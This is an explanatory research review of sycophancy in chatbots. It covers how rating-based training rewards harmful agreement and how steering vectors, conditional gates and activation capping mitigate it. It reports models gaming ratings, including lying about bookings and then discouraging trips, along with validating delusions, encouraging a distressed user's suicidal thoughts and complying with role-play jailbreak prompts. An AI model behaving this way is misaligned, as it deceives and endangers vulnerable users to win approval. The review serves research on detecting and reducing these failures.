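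Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter was consistently best. In the therapy and political settings, the judge could detect overtly harmful answers, but the model still learned to produce them from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying that the booking had gone through, but the model instead tried to put users off booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This behaviour was subtler, because users would soon discover a false booking but might never notice that the chatbot had talked them out of a trip. Users still gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model found another way to avoid those ratings. Collecting ratings on the day of travel, when users know whether they have a ticket, would address the lying more directly.

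### Do real users reward harmful answers?

Both experiments used simulated users rather than real people. The researchers chose which users would reward harm, and Williams and colleagues wrote signs of vulnerability into most of the profiles. The experiments therefore show what training can do with a certain kind of feedback, but other evidence is needed to show whether real users give it. All the models were also small and date from 2024.

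In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated, and flagged those with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Flagged conversations received a thumbs-up more often than average. The users may have liked something else in the conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a franker answer. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that people mark down answers that are bad for them.

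Severe cases are much rarer than 2%. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076%, or about one in 1,300. With cases this rare, a model might see too few examples to learn to recognise these users, but a widely used chatbot would supply many conversations to learn from.

Companies may also use ratings less directly than the experiments did. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators because user signals were noisy, and it used predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up only to select training examples. Even so, it optimized one version too far. That version's answers beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time according to a reward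 model trained on user conversations, but in a live test a measure of how deeply people engaged fell by 2.9%. Meta has since tried to keep that win rate below 65%. This limit probably reduces how far a model can exploit flaws in the ratings, but Meta chose it by watching average engagement, which harm to a few users would barely change.

### How much of the pressure comes from feedback

Preference training makes a model more sycophantic only where the reward favours agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees with it a share q of the time. If agreeing answers all score Δ points more than correcting ones, ideal training of strength β changes the share to

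q′ = q·e^(βΔ) / (q·e^(βΔ) + 1 − q)

If β and Δ are both 1, training raises a model's rate of agreement from 20% to 40%, but from 1% to less than 3%. The same flaw in the ratings therefore does much less damage to a model that already corrects its users reliably.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreeing with a user above correcting them. They used factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. Agreement scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions, and correction scored higher for the rest. They then had a model write many answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. This increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it where correction did.

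Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, traced the pressure to agree through human ratings, automated judges and information about the user. For the ratings, they used three public datasets in which people had chosen between answers. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

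| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues emphasise that much of it occurs where the user is right and agreement is appropriate. That is a fair reading of HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from paid workers, and of Community Alignment, which drew on annotators in five countries, but it fits Chatbot Arena less well. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, and it roughly doubled from low to high stakes. Its votes come from real users of an open website, so it is probably the closest of the three datasets to thumbs-up ratings in a product.

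When a judge model scores answers during training, its instructions can themselves encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and had Claude turn them into scoring rules. They didn't mention sycophancy to Claude, but its rule for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

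They then trained a model with 3 billion weights on each rule and on its opposite. Models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for the opposites and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The gap between values and opposites was positive for all 20 values and grew during training, so the mechanism looks real. But the effect is modest even for values chosen to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

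Information about the user had a larger effect, without further training. Across 14 finished models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. We can't rank the three sources exactly, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured preferences in the datasets without training a model on them. Feedback seems to be one of several shared causes, and how much it contributes depends on who gives it.

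### Changing what the training rewards

The easiest change is to rewrite a judge's instructions so that "supportive" doesn't mean agreeing. Changing who rates the answers could do more, because Community Alignment's annotators showed little preference for agreement. A warm tone did no harm by itself in Cheng and colleagues' trials, so models could keep it, and neither change would necessarily leave users less comforted.

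Removing validation-seekers from the pool of users would reduce value along with harm. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, the trained models distinguished people at fault from people who were not about as well as before training, but they endorsed more of both. Endorsement of people not at fault rose from 61% to between 67% and 78%. Without validation-seekers, the model would go back to wrongly endorsing about a third of at-fault posters, but it would also reassure fewer of the people who deserved it.

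Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty that would come closer to separating the harm from what most users value. It lowers the reward only when an answer agrees with a false belief, by just enough to stop such agreement from becoming more common than it was before training. Warm answers and deserved agreement keep their full reward. But the penalty needs a detector that can recognise both false beliefs and subtle agreement, and the booking experiment shows how a model can exploit whatever a detector misses. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty mathematically and haven't trained a model with it. When Zhang and colleagues tried their own penalties, one version eliminated the unwanted endorsement in one training run, reduced it in another and failed in a third.

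Developers could also withhold user profiles from the model. Doing this with a finished model should reduce inappropriate agreement, and developers could limit it to questions where the user may need correcting. Doing it during training would remove the cue that Llama used to identify the vulnerable 2% of users. But if many users seek validation, a model that can't identify them may learn to validate everyone.

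## Whether harmful and valued behaviours are separate inside the model

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to encourage the harmful plans of a few users while giving everyone else sound advice. Something inside the model must have differed between the two kinds of conversation, but a developer may still be unable to switch off the harmful behaviour without affecting the sound advice. Steering experiments test whether this is possible.

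### Computing a direction

Researchers usually compute a steering vector as a *difference in means*. They run the model on examples with and without some behaviour, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

w = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the activations are (0, 2) and (2, 4) in two replies that agree with a user's false claim, and (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in two replies that correct it. The averages are (1, 3) and (0, 0), and subtracting the second from the first gives (1, 3) as the direction for sycophantic agreement. If the activations average (3, 1) when the model agrees with a true claim, subtracting the same average for corrections gives (3, 1) as the direction for genuine agreement.

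The *cosine* of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it is

(1×3 + 3×1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.6

If a developer subtracts (1, 3) from the activations to reduce sycophancy, the activations also move back 60% as far along the genuine-agreement direction, (3, 1). The developer can avoid this by first subtracting the overlap, 0.6 × (3, 1), from (1, 3). The result, (−0.8, 2.4), is at right angles to the genuine-agreement direction and keeps 64% of the original effect along the sycophancy direction. If the cosine were 0.99, the same step would keep only 2%, and the developer would have to steer about 50 times as hard to get the original effect.

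Even if the directions differ, the harmful behaviour can be removed on its own only if the model also uses those directions separately when it writes. A direction may reflect a behaviour without producing it, in which case changing the direction wouldn't change the behaviour.

### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* reports steering tests of three behaviours: sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement, and praise such as calling the user brilliant. The researchers kept only simple sums and factual questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts when no user had suggested an answer. If the model then repeated a user's wrong answer, it probably knew the right one.

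In Qwen3-30B, which has 48 layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost the same in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. In those layers, the activations mostly distinguished agreement from disagreement. By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat after layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. The researchers found the same pattern in four other open models with 4 to 70 billion weights.

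They then steered three of the models along each direction. The first number in each cell is the average change in the behaviour they were steering, and the second is the average of the largest change in either of the other two, both in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
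| Llama 8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

These are averages over all layers, including many where steering did little. The side effects were small compared with the intended effects in every case, and steering along one direction stayed selective after the researchers removed the directions of the other two behaviours.

The experiment gives fairly good evidence that these models can defer more to mistaken users without changing how they treat users who are right. The sycophancy direction might have encoded falsehood rather than deference, because the model's answer was always false when it agreed sycophantically and true when it agreed genuinely. If so, pushing a model along that direction should have made it agree less with true claims, but its rate of genuine agreement barely changed.

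### Reducing sycophancy is harder than adding it

A developer, though, wants to make models less sycophantic. Because the researchers had selected easy questions, the unsteered models almost never agreed with a false claim, so the main test could only show increases in sycophancy. A harder benchmark in the same paper tests whether steering can reduce it. The benchmark has 2,451 prompts about common misconceptions, including one in which the user suggests that there is a secret military base under Denver airport.

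Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers. Subtracting the sycophancy direction lowered this by only about a tenth, to 45.3%. Agreement with true claims was rare even before steering, so its small drop from 6.2% to 6.0%, about five answers, doesn't show that the side effect is negligible. A third benchmark tested conversations in which the user keeps pressing a false belief. For this benchmark, the paper reports only the effect of adding sycophancy, which made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier.

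Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, suggest a reason for the difference between adding and removing. They had a version of Gemma-2 respond to 948 situations involving social pressure while playing characters who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The three kinds of sycophancy could be told apart perfectly using the model's activations, but a classifier that read only the replies was right 57.8% of the time. When they added a few directions specific to one kind during a neutral conversation, they reproduced 86% of the change in behaviour for warm agreement, 98% for approval-seeking and 40% for conflict avoidance.

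When Jain and colleagues removed the same directions from sycophantic conversations, the effect on the model's next word was less than 7% of the effect of blanking the whole layer. Blanking a layer is so drastic that even a useful intervention might have a small effect by comparison. But they also found that the three kinds share one dominant direction, and that much of the information about each remains elsewhere after its own directions are removed. If the model can reach the same answer in several ways, weakening one of them may not reduce sycophancy much, even though strengthening it is enough to increase sycophancy.

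The separation of praise from agreement leaves open whether the model also separates flattery from deserved encouragement. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, the users introduced themselves as mathematics professors, so that any praise for a simple sum would be excessive. The direction therefore only separates praise from its absence. A follow-up, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), defines excessive praise as praise beyond what a contribution deserves, given its quality and the user's expected ability. For example, congratulating a five-year-old on a correct sum is fine, but congratulating an engineer in the same way is excessive.

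By this standard, 12.0% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15.1% from GPT-5.4 contained excessive praise. Claude's share was 41.9% on moral questions and 0.3% on chemistry. Steering against praise in general might remove much of the flattery, but would probably also take some encouragement away from the five-year-old. To show that flattery and encouragement can be separated, researchers would need to find a direction that distinguishes deserved from undeserved praise, then steer along it.

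### A test of both sides

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested how steering Llama-3-8B against sycophancy affects agreement that the model should keep. A user stated a view and asked whether the model agreed, then took the opposite view in a separate conversation. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is following the user, while one that agrees that the earth is round but not that it is flat is correct.

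On seven of the 25 topics, the model agreed with both views more than 60% of the time, which was Buchan's standard for sycophancy. Most of these topics were matters of taste, such as tea or coffee. Buchan then computed the average activation when the model disagreed minus the average when it agreed, and added this vector at layer 8.

Sycophantic agreement started at 93% and fell by 89%, while agreement with true statements started at 96% and fell by only 14%. The vector's effect was evidently selective, but it also made the model less willing to affirm that the moon landing was real and that vaccines don't cause autism. In separate tests of different strengths, the strength that reduced sycophantic agreement to 9% left the model affirming established facts only 72% of the time. Halving that strength raised sycophantic agreement by 24 points, to 33%, but raised affirmation of established facts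 by only 6 points, to 78%.

A test with only false statements would have missed this side effect, because the model almost never agreed that the earth was flat, with or without steering.

The side effect also depended on the prompt. In the main experiment, the prompt told the model to answer as a friend having a casual chat. With a neutral prompt, the model agreed on the sycophantic topics only 5% of the time before any steering. Yet at the same steering strength, the vector reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 70% under the neutral prompt and by only 3% under the friendly one. If a developer left such a vector on for everyone, the largest loss of accuracy could come in conversations with little or no sycophancy to correct.

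### Why the results disagree

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* and Buchan disagree less about whether steering can target sycophancy if we compare their results as proportions instead of percentage points. The first seems to show that it can, and the second that it can't. In the first paper, steering removed 9% of Qwen's sycophantic agreement and 3% of its genuine agreement on the harder benchmark, a ratio of about three to one. Buchan's vector removed 89% and 14%, or about six to one. The Qwen figure for genuine agreement is based on very few answers, but it gives no reason to think that steering was more precise than in Buchan's study. The loss of genuine agreement may be easier to see in Buchan's results partly because the intended effect was so much larger.

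The researchers also built their vectors from different contrasts. Buchan pooled both kinds of agreement. In the example with two numbers, disagreement averages (0, 0), sycophantic agreement (1, 3) and genuine agreement (3, 1), so an equal mixture of the two kinds of agreement averages (2, 2). A vector along (2, 2) moves activations equally far along the sycophantic and genuine directions, even though those directions differ. Buchan found something close to this in the real model, where the activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied clearly different regions but the steering vector overlapped almost equally with both.

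*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* contrasted sycophantic agreement with replies that lacked it, including genuine agreement. With equal numbers of genuine agreements and corrections on the other side, the example gives

(1, 3) − (1.5, 0.5) = (−0.5, 2.5)

This vector moves activations seven times as far along the sycophantic direction as along the genuine one. The contrast alone could therefore produce much of the difference between the two studies.

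Buchan interprets the result as a gap between what researchers can read from a model and what they can change in it. That may be true, but a vector computed from pooled agreement doesn't test this fairly, because pooling doesn't distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement. A better test would compute a direction from the two kinds separately, subtract it from Buchan's model, and ask about both sides of each topic again.

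The contrast doesn't explain why the same vector reduced sycophantic agreement so much more than agreement with facts. The model may have agreed almost every time in both cases but favoured agreement by a smaller margin when it was being sycophantic, which would make those answers easier to change. Buchan suggests that the two kinds of agreement may also respond differently as the model generates its answer token by token.

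The layer may matter too, but it can't be the whole explanation. Layer 8 is a quarter of the way through Llama-3-8B, and at the same relative depth in Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions had only just begun to separate. However, Buchan also found side effects at layer 16, halfway through Llama, and the two directions were far apart at that relative depth in Qwen. At layer 24, steering had hardly any effect on either kind of agreement.

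Both studies included a Llama model with 8 billion weights, which limits how much the choice of model can explain. The model does affect how well steering works, though. Buchan's method lowered sycophantic agreement in Mistral-7B only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of side effects.

Buchan recorded the activations just before the model started its answer, while *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* recorded them at the end of a finished answer. In Llama-70B, a direction computed at the end ranked arithmetic examples with the behaviour above those without it 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two fragments earlier, this fell to 68%. Signs of sycophancy that are obvious in a complete answer may be much weaker while the model can still change it.

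Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for such early signs. They put trivia questions to two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, challenged the correct answers, and recorded the activations just before each model replied. The models switched to a wrong answer in 42% and 43% of cases. In a pilot with 52 examples from one model, a difference-in-means direction ranked cases correctly 81% of the time, but on questions not used to calculate it, it did little better than chance (53%). With more examples, the best scores on such questions were 58% and 55%.

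The first result was spurious because there were too few examples. Each activation contained 1,536 numbers, so the averages of two small groups will always differ in some of them. The same method detected perfectly whether the user had challenged the answer, so it could find a strong signal. Larger models may well have a clearer signal for giving in, but a steering vector tested only on the examples used to compute it deserves little trust.

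*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that strong steering against sycophancy made a model reluctant to affirm even uncontroversial truths. In one example, the model said it lacked the ability "to disagree or disagree with a mathematical statement". But the sceptic and judge vectors in *Playing Devil's Advocate* reduced sycophancy while preserving accuracy when the user was right, according to Aamir and Bin Adil's summary. Steering against sycophancy can therefore make a model less willing to agree with true statements, but it does not always do so.

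### Steering warmth and sycophancy together

Besides making a model agree less with false claims while still accepting true ones, a developer would like to keep the warmth that many users value. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tested this in Llama-2-7B, an open model released in 2023.

To find the warmth direction, they had newer models write each of 1,000 replies in five tones, from very cold to very warm. The facts, the advice and the degree of agreement had to stay the same, so the direction should have captured how the model spoke rather than whether it agreed. The researchers then measured how often Llama preferred the sycophantic or the warm option when it had two to choose from:

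| Steering | Sycophantic option | Warm option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, with ordinary vectors | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, with the overlap removed | 51.5% | 42.0–43.0% |

Steering the model against sycophancy reduced its warmth almost as much as its sycophancy. Adding an ordinary warmth vector restored little of that warmth. When the researchers first removed the overlap between the sycophancy and warmth directions, they recovered about two-fifths of the warmth that was still missing with the ordinary vector, but the model remained much colder than it was before steering.

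In the other direction, more warmth didn't produce more sycophancy. This is only weakly reassuring, because the warmth vector had a small effect and the model already chose the sycophantic option 85% of the time.

Ogasawara and colleagues suggest that some examples contained elements of both traits despite their efforts to separate them. Few of the activations they collected fell in the warm, non-sycophantic region that a developer would want. Warm replies also tended to be longer, so the warmth direction may partly encode length. These flaws make it hard to tell how much of the trade-off comes from the model and how much from the examples.

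The result agrees with the finding that suppressing the "loving" direction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less sycophantic but harsher. Together they suggest that warmth and sycophancy overlap too much inside some models for a simple correction to separate them. Training may still be able to do so where steering can't. Shi and colleagues' task-matched training produced models that were more honest than uniformly warm ones and only slightly less empathetic.

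### Side effects on other behaviour

A vector that leaves warmth and true agreement alone could still change something nobody thought to check. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) therefore compared five steering methods on three open models with between 2 and 8 billion weights. They measured the effects on 18 sets of questions, covering topics from political views and moral judgement to reasoning and sycophancy.

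They express the intended effect as a share of the room for improvement, so raising a score from 80% to 90% counts as 50%. For the side effects, they take the change in score on each of the other question sets and calculate

side effect = √(average of the squared changes)

Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling out, and it gives large changes more weight. With 16 other sets, a 40-point change in one counts the same as a 10-point change in all 16. The measure also counts improvements as side effects. A developer therefore needs to look at individual results, especially when one bad change could seriously hurt a few users.

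Steering against hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements, worked in some models and failed in others. On Gemma-2-2B, four of the five methods made hallucination slightly worse on average. On Llama-3.1-8B, two methods substantially reduced one kind of hallucination. But steering against another kind moved Llama's political answers to the right and Gemma's to the left. A developer would have had no reason to expect either shift from the purpose of the vector.

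Steering against social bias had smaller intended effects, always less than 20% of the possible improvement, partly because the models already did well. Even so, it unpredictably changed how often two of the models hallucinated. In one version of the experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B, reducing stereotyped assumptions made the model more willing to agree with openly toxic statements.

Siu and colleagues found the largest side effects of steering in moral and political judgement and in social behaviours, a group that includes sycophancy, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. In the worst case, a score for social behaviour fell by 76%, while reasoning barely changed. A developer who checked a steered model only on exams would miss the changes most relevant to vulnerable users. Some of the worst effects came from vectors that stop a model refusing harmful requests, which no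 responsible developer would add to a product. The researchers also didn't steer against sycophancy, so their results show that it can change as a side effect, but not what else would change if a developer reduced it.

They also compared steering every conversation with steering only when the prompt resembles the cases the vector is meant for. This *conditional steering* is a form of targeted mitigation, with a gate based on the model's own activations. They used two versions of unconditional steering. In one, they chose the settings with the largest intended effect. In the other, they first rejected settings that changed the model's responses to ordinary prompts too much.

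Without this check, side effects often more than doubled. Conditional steering generally matched or exceeded the intended effect of the unchecked version, with smaller side effects. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective option and had only slightly more side effects than the checked version. For bias, it often activated when it shouldn't have, because the relevant prompts were too similar to ordinary ones.

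A gate also can't prevent a steering vector's side effects in the conversations where the vector is applied. When the researchers steered Llama conditionally against one kind of hallucination, the model still became more biased, less moral in its judgements and more willing to comply with harmful requests. If vulnerable users are the ones who trigger the gate, they will also get these side effects.

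Editing the steering vector itself may make steering safer. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that steering makes models less safe partly because of a separable component of the vector, which developers can remove with little loss of the intended effect.

### From small models to products

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Most of these experiments therefore used open models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and the largest model steered had 30 billion. The pattern in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* was similar across model sizes, but the side effects that Siu and colleagues measured varied so much between models that a company would have to repeat the tests on its own model.

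The prompts were also short. Most consisted of one question, and even the benchmark with repeated pressure lasted only a few turns. Siu and colleagues found little change in reasoning about long documents, but they didn't test a long relationship with a user. These experiments can't show whether a vector that acts on every fragment of text would keep a model steady over hundreds of messages or cause small distortions that accumulate.

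None of these studies involved real users either. Someone who relies on a chatbot for comfort might find it ruined by a fall in its warmth score from 61.5% to 43%, or might hardly notice. Kirk and colleagues did use steering to control the strength of a chatbot's behaviour in a trial with people, but their vector raised sycophancy and relationship-seeking together. To test whether users would miss the sycophancy, researchers could steer a chatbot against sycophancy alone, check that its warmth and its agreement with true statements had stayed the same, and then randomly assign people to that chatbot or an ordinary one.

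## Corrections that act only when a risk is detected

A steering vector that makes a model colder, or less willing to confirm facts, does less damage if it isn't applied in most conversations. Conditional steering therefore combines a correction to the model's activations with a gate that applies it only when a risk is detected. It fails if the gate misses the risk or if the correction doesn't change the harmful behaviour.

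### Adding a gate to a steering vector

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced the basic method. They compute a *condition vector* c from the model's activations on prompts that do and don't belong to some category, such as hate speech. When a new prompt arrives, the gate measures how similar the activations h are to their own projection onto c, which gives a number s. The model then continues with

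h' = h + f(s)·a·v

where v is a *behaviour vector* (here, one that makes the model refuse) and a is the steering strength. The function f(s) is 1 if s is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a prompt gets the whole correction or none of it. In some layers the risky prompts have the lower similarity, and the gate opens below the threshold instead.

To build a gate for harmful requests in general, Lee and colleagues compared 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with as many ordinary ones, and searched for the layer and threshold that best separated them. They then tested it on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table shows how often three of the models refused, before and after:

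| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Without the gate, the same behaviour vector made the models refuse harmless prompts too. The gate prevents most of these unnecessary refusals, but the test contained almost equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. If only one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, Qwen would refuse about 49 extra harmless prompts for every extra harmful one. Refusal is also a poor response to someone in distress. The same gate could trigger a gentler correction, such as a vector against sycophancy, but Lee and colleagues tested only refusal.

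### Finer gates

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, a method first released in December 2025, replaced the switch with a dial. A *probe*, which is a simple classifier that reads the activations, gives a number g between 0 and 1 for each fragment of text at each layer. If T(h) stands for the activations after full steering, the model uses

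h' = (1 − g)·h + g·T(h)

When g is 0.1, the activations move a tenth of the way. The probe needs very little training data. For toxic language, the researchers used 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences.

Steering a model only when a probe detects the targeted subject can preserve its output on unrelated subjects. In a harmless demonstration, researchers steered a model away from the subject of bananas, then gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. The model drifted into computer code under ordinary steering, but continued the story of the old man and his children when the probe was used.

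For toxicity, they compared methods by running each at the highest strength that stayed within two limits. The model could lose at most 3% of its score on a knowledge test, and its *perplexity* (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) could rise by at most 5%.

| Method | Gemma 2B: toxicity | Gemma 2B: knowledge | Qwen 7B: toxicity | Qwen 7B: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18.5% | 53.1% | 29.4% | 74.2% |
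| Steering with no gate | 4.5% | 51.8% | 14.2% | 73.1% |
| On-off gate | 14.1% | 53.1% | 11.1% | 74.3% |
| Same steering, scaled by a probe | 3.5% | 51.8% | 9.8% | 73.0% |

The probe reduced toxicity more than ungated steering did, with about the same loss of knowledge. Lee and colleagues' on-off gate caused no loss of knowledge in either model, but it raised Qwen's perplexity by about 4% and did little to reduce Gemma's toxicity. A developer who cares most about the users who were never at risk might still prefer this gate.

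The probe can also fail to tell risky text from ordinary text, in which case its output hovers around 0.5 and the model is steered moderately everywhere. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues count this partly as an advantage, because the method is then no worse than ordinary steering. For a harm that affects only a few users, this failure would turn a targeted mitigation into a global one without any obvious sign.

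*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, September 2026) made the correction itself more selective. The earlier methods shift every number in the activations whenever the gate opens. GAPS shifts a number only if it reliably differs between toxic and harmless examples and its current value is more typical of the toxic ones. In Gemma-3 4B, the toxicity rate fell from 6.52% to 3.52% with the probe alone and to 0.48% with GAPS added. The corresponding rates in Qwen-3 1.7B were 6.42%, 4.06% and 2.32%.

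These figures come from the same kind of fixed allowance, and GAPS used more of it. GAPS raised Gemma's perplexity by 3%, whereas the probe alone had slightly lowered it. At that setting, the extra precision removed more toxicity but did not protect ordinary text any better.

GAPS also treats toxic and harmless text as equally likely in advance. If the true share of toxic text is π, Bayes' rule says that a value x should count as toxic only when

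p(x | toxic) / p(x | harmless) > (1 − π)/π

The right-hand side is 1 when π is a half, as GAPS assumes, but 999 when π is one in 1,000. The probe has already screened out some ordinary text, so the appropriate figure is probably in between. Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge that developers who expect mostly harmless text could lower π, but they haven't tested this.

Toxic language is an easy target for all these methods, since a few words often give it away. A reply that confirms a delusion may contain only friendly, ordinary words, so a gate for that harm needs a different signal.

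### The Assistant Axis

One candidate is the character that the model is playing. Developers train language models to speak as one particular character, a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far a model has moved from that character. They had three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights answer 240 questions as themselves and in 275 roles. The axis is a difference in means:

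v = average activation as the Assistant − average activation across the roles

Consultants, evaluators and reviewers are near the Assistant end, and ghosts, bards and hermits are near the other.

The researchers then had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing tasks but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept models at the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience moved them away from it.

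Lu and colleagues' general explanation for why models drift away from the Assistant is that training ties them to it only loosely. Their results don't explain why emotional messages in particular cause this drift. One plausible reason is that in human writing, the person who answers a painful confession is usually a friend or lover rather than a consultant, so the model continues in a friend's or lover's voice.

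A study of a smaller model fits this account. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Gemma-3 4B into thousands of more interpretable components. One component was active in nearly all stories and most role-play, but in only 4.3% of ordinary assistant conversations. The figure was 23% when the user expressed stress and 16% when the user expressed anger. In such cases the assistant sometimes became theatrical, with stage directions and odd, immersive wording. Gemma switched into this mode at once, while a Llama model shifted into it over several turns.

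### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues' correction, *activation capping*, stops the model from moving too far from the Assistant. If v now has length one and τ is the chosen limit, then

h' = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5. If the activations score 8 along the axis, the minimum of 8 − 5 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If they score 3, the minimum of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the score back up to 5. Despite its name, the cap works as a floor. The comparison with τ is the gate, so the correction applies only when the score is below τ, and it grows with the shortfall.

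The cap may act more often than this suggests. The researchers got the best results with τ at the 25th percentile of a large set of answers, most of them from role-play. That value was also close to the average for ordinary Assistant answers. If ordinary answers are spread evenly around their average, the cap would push about half of them at least slightly.

The main test used 1,100 prompts that tell the model to adopt a character willing to help with something harmful. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen-32B and Llama-70B. Such prompts had succeeded 65–89% of the time across the models before capping, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. Lu and colleagues chose the capping setting, out of many, that did best on these same tests, so it may do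 somewhat worse on new ones.

The evidence on vulnerable users comes from a few staged conversations. In one, a simulated user in emotional distress became attached to Llama-70B. The model was cautious at first but came to claim a special relationship with the user, and its activations moved steadily away from the Assistant end. The user withdrew from other people and eventually expressed suicidal thoughts, which the model encouraged, failing to recognise the emergency. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the cap on, the model stayed supportive, suggested contact with other people and identified the signs of serious distress. In another conversation, Qwen told a user with a growing theory about AI consciousness that they were not losing touch with reality, despite their family's concern. With the cap, it hedged and did not reinforce the belief.

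These examples are encouraging and involve the harm that matters most here, but there are only a handful. A replay also can't show how a real user would have replied to a more careful answer.

Two later experiments suggest that returning a model to the Assistant end doesn't always restore its behaviour. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models after long coding sessions, when many start to claim personal preferences, such as a favourite programming language. Steering Qwen-32B back along the axis moved its activations as intended, but its answers became slightly less Assistant-like, if anything. This isn't a direct test of the cap, because Ding and colleagues steered one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues capped eight and found that one wasn't enough. *Social Priors* (2026) used the released cap on versions of Qwen-32B that fine-tuning had moved away from the Assistant.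 The cap didn't change how strongly they endorsed the picture of the world they had been trained on. The axis may therefore control some of the behaviour that comes with drift and only correlate with the rest.

A simpler correction, which doesn't require access to activations, worked better in Ding and colleagues' tests. They inserted a short scripted exchange that restated the model's role and gave an example of the expected kind of answer. This restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they measured. Nobody has shown that it would also stop a model from confirming a delusion.

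### What a gate can detect

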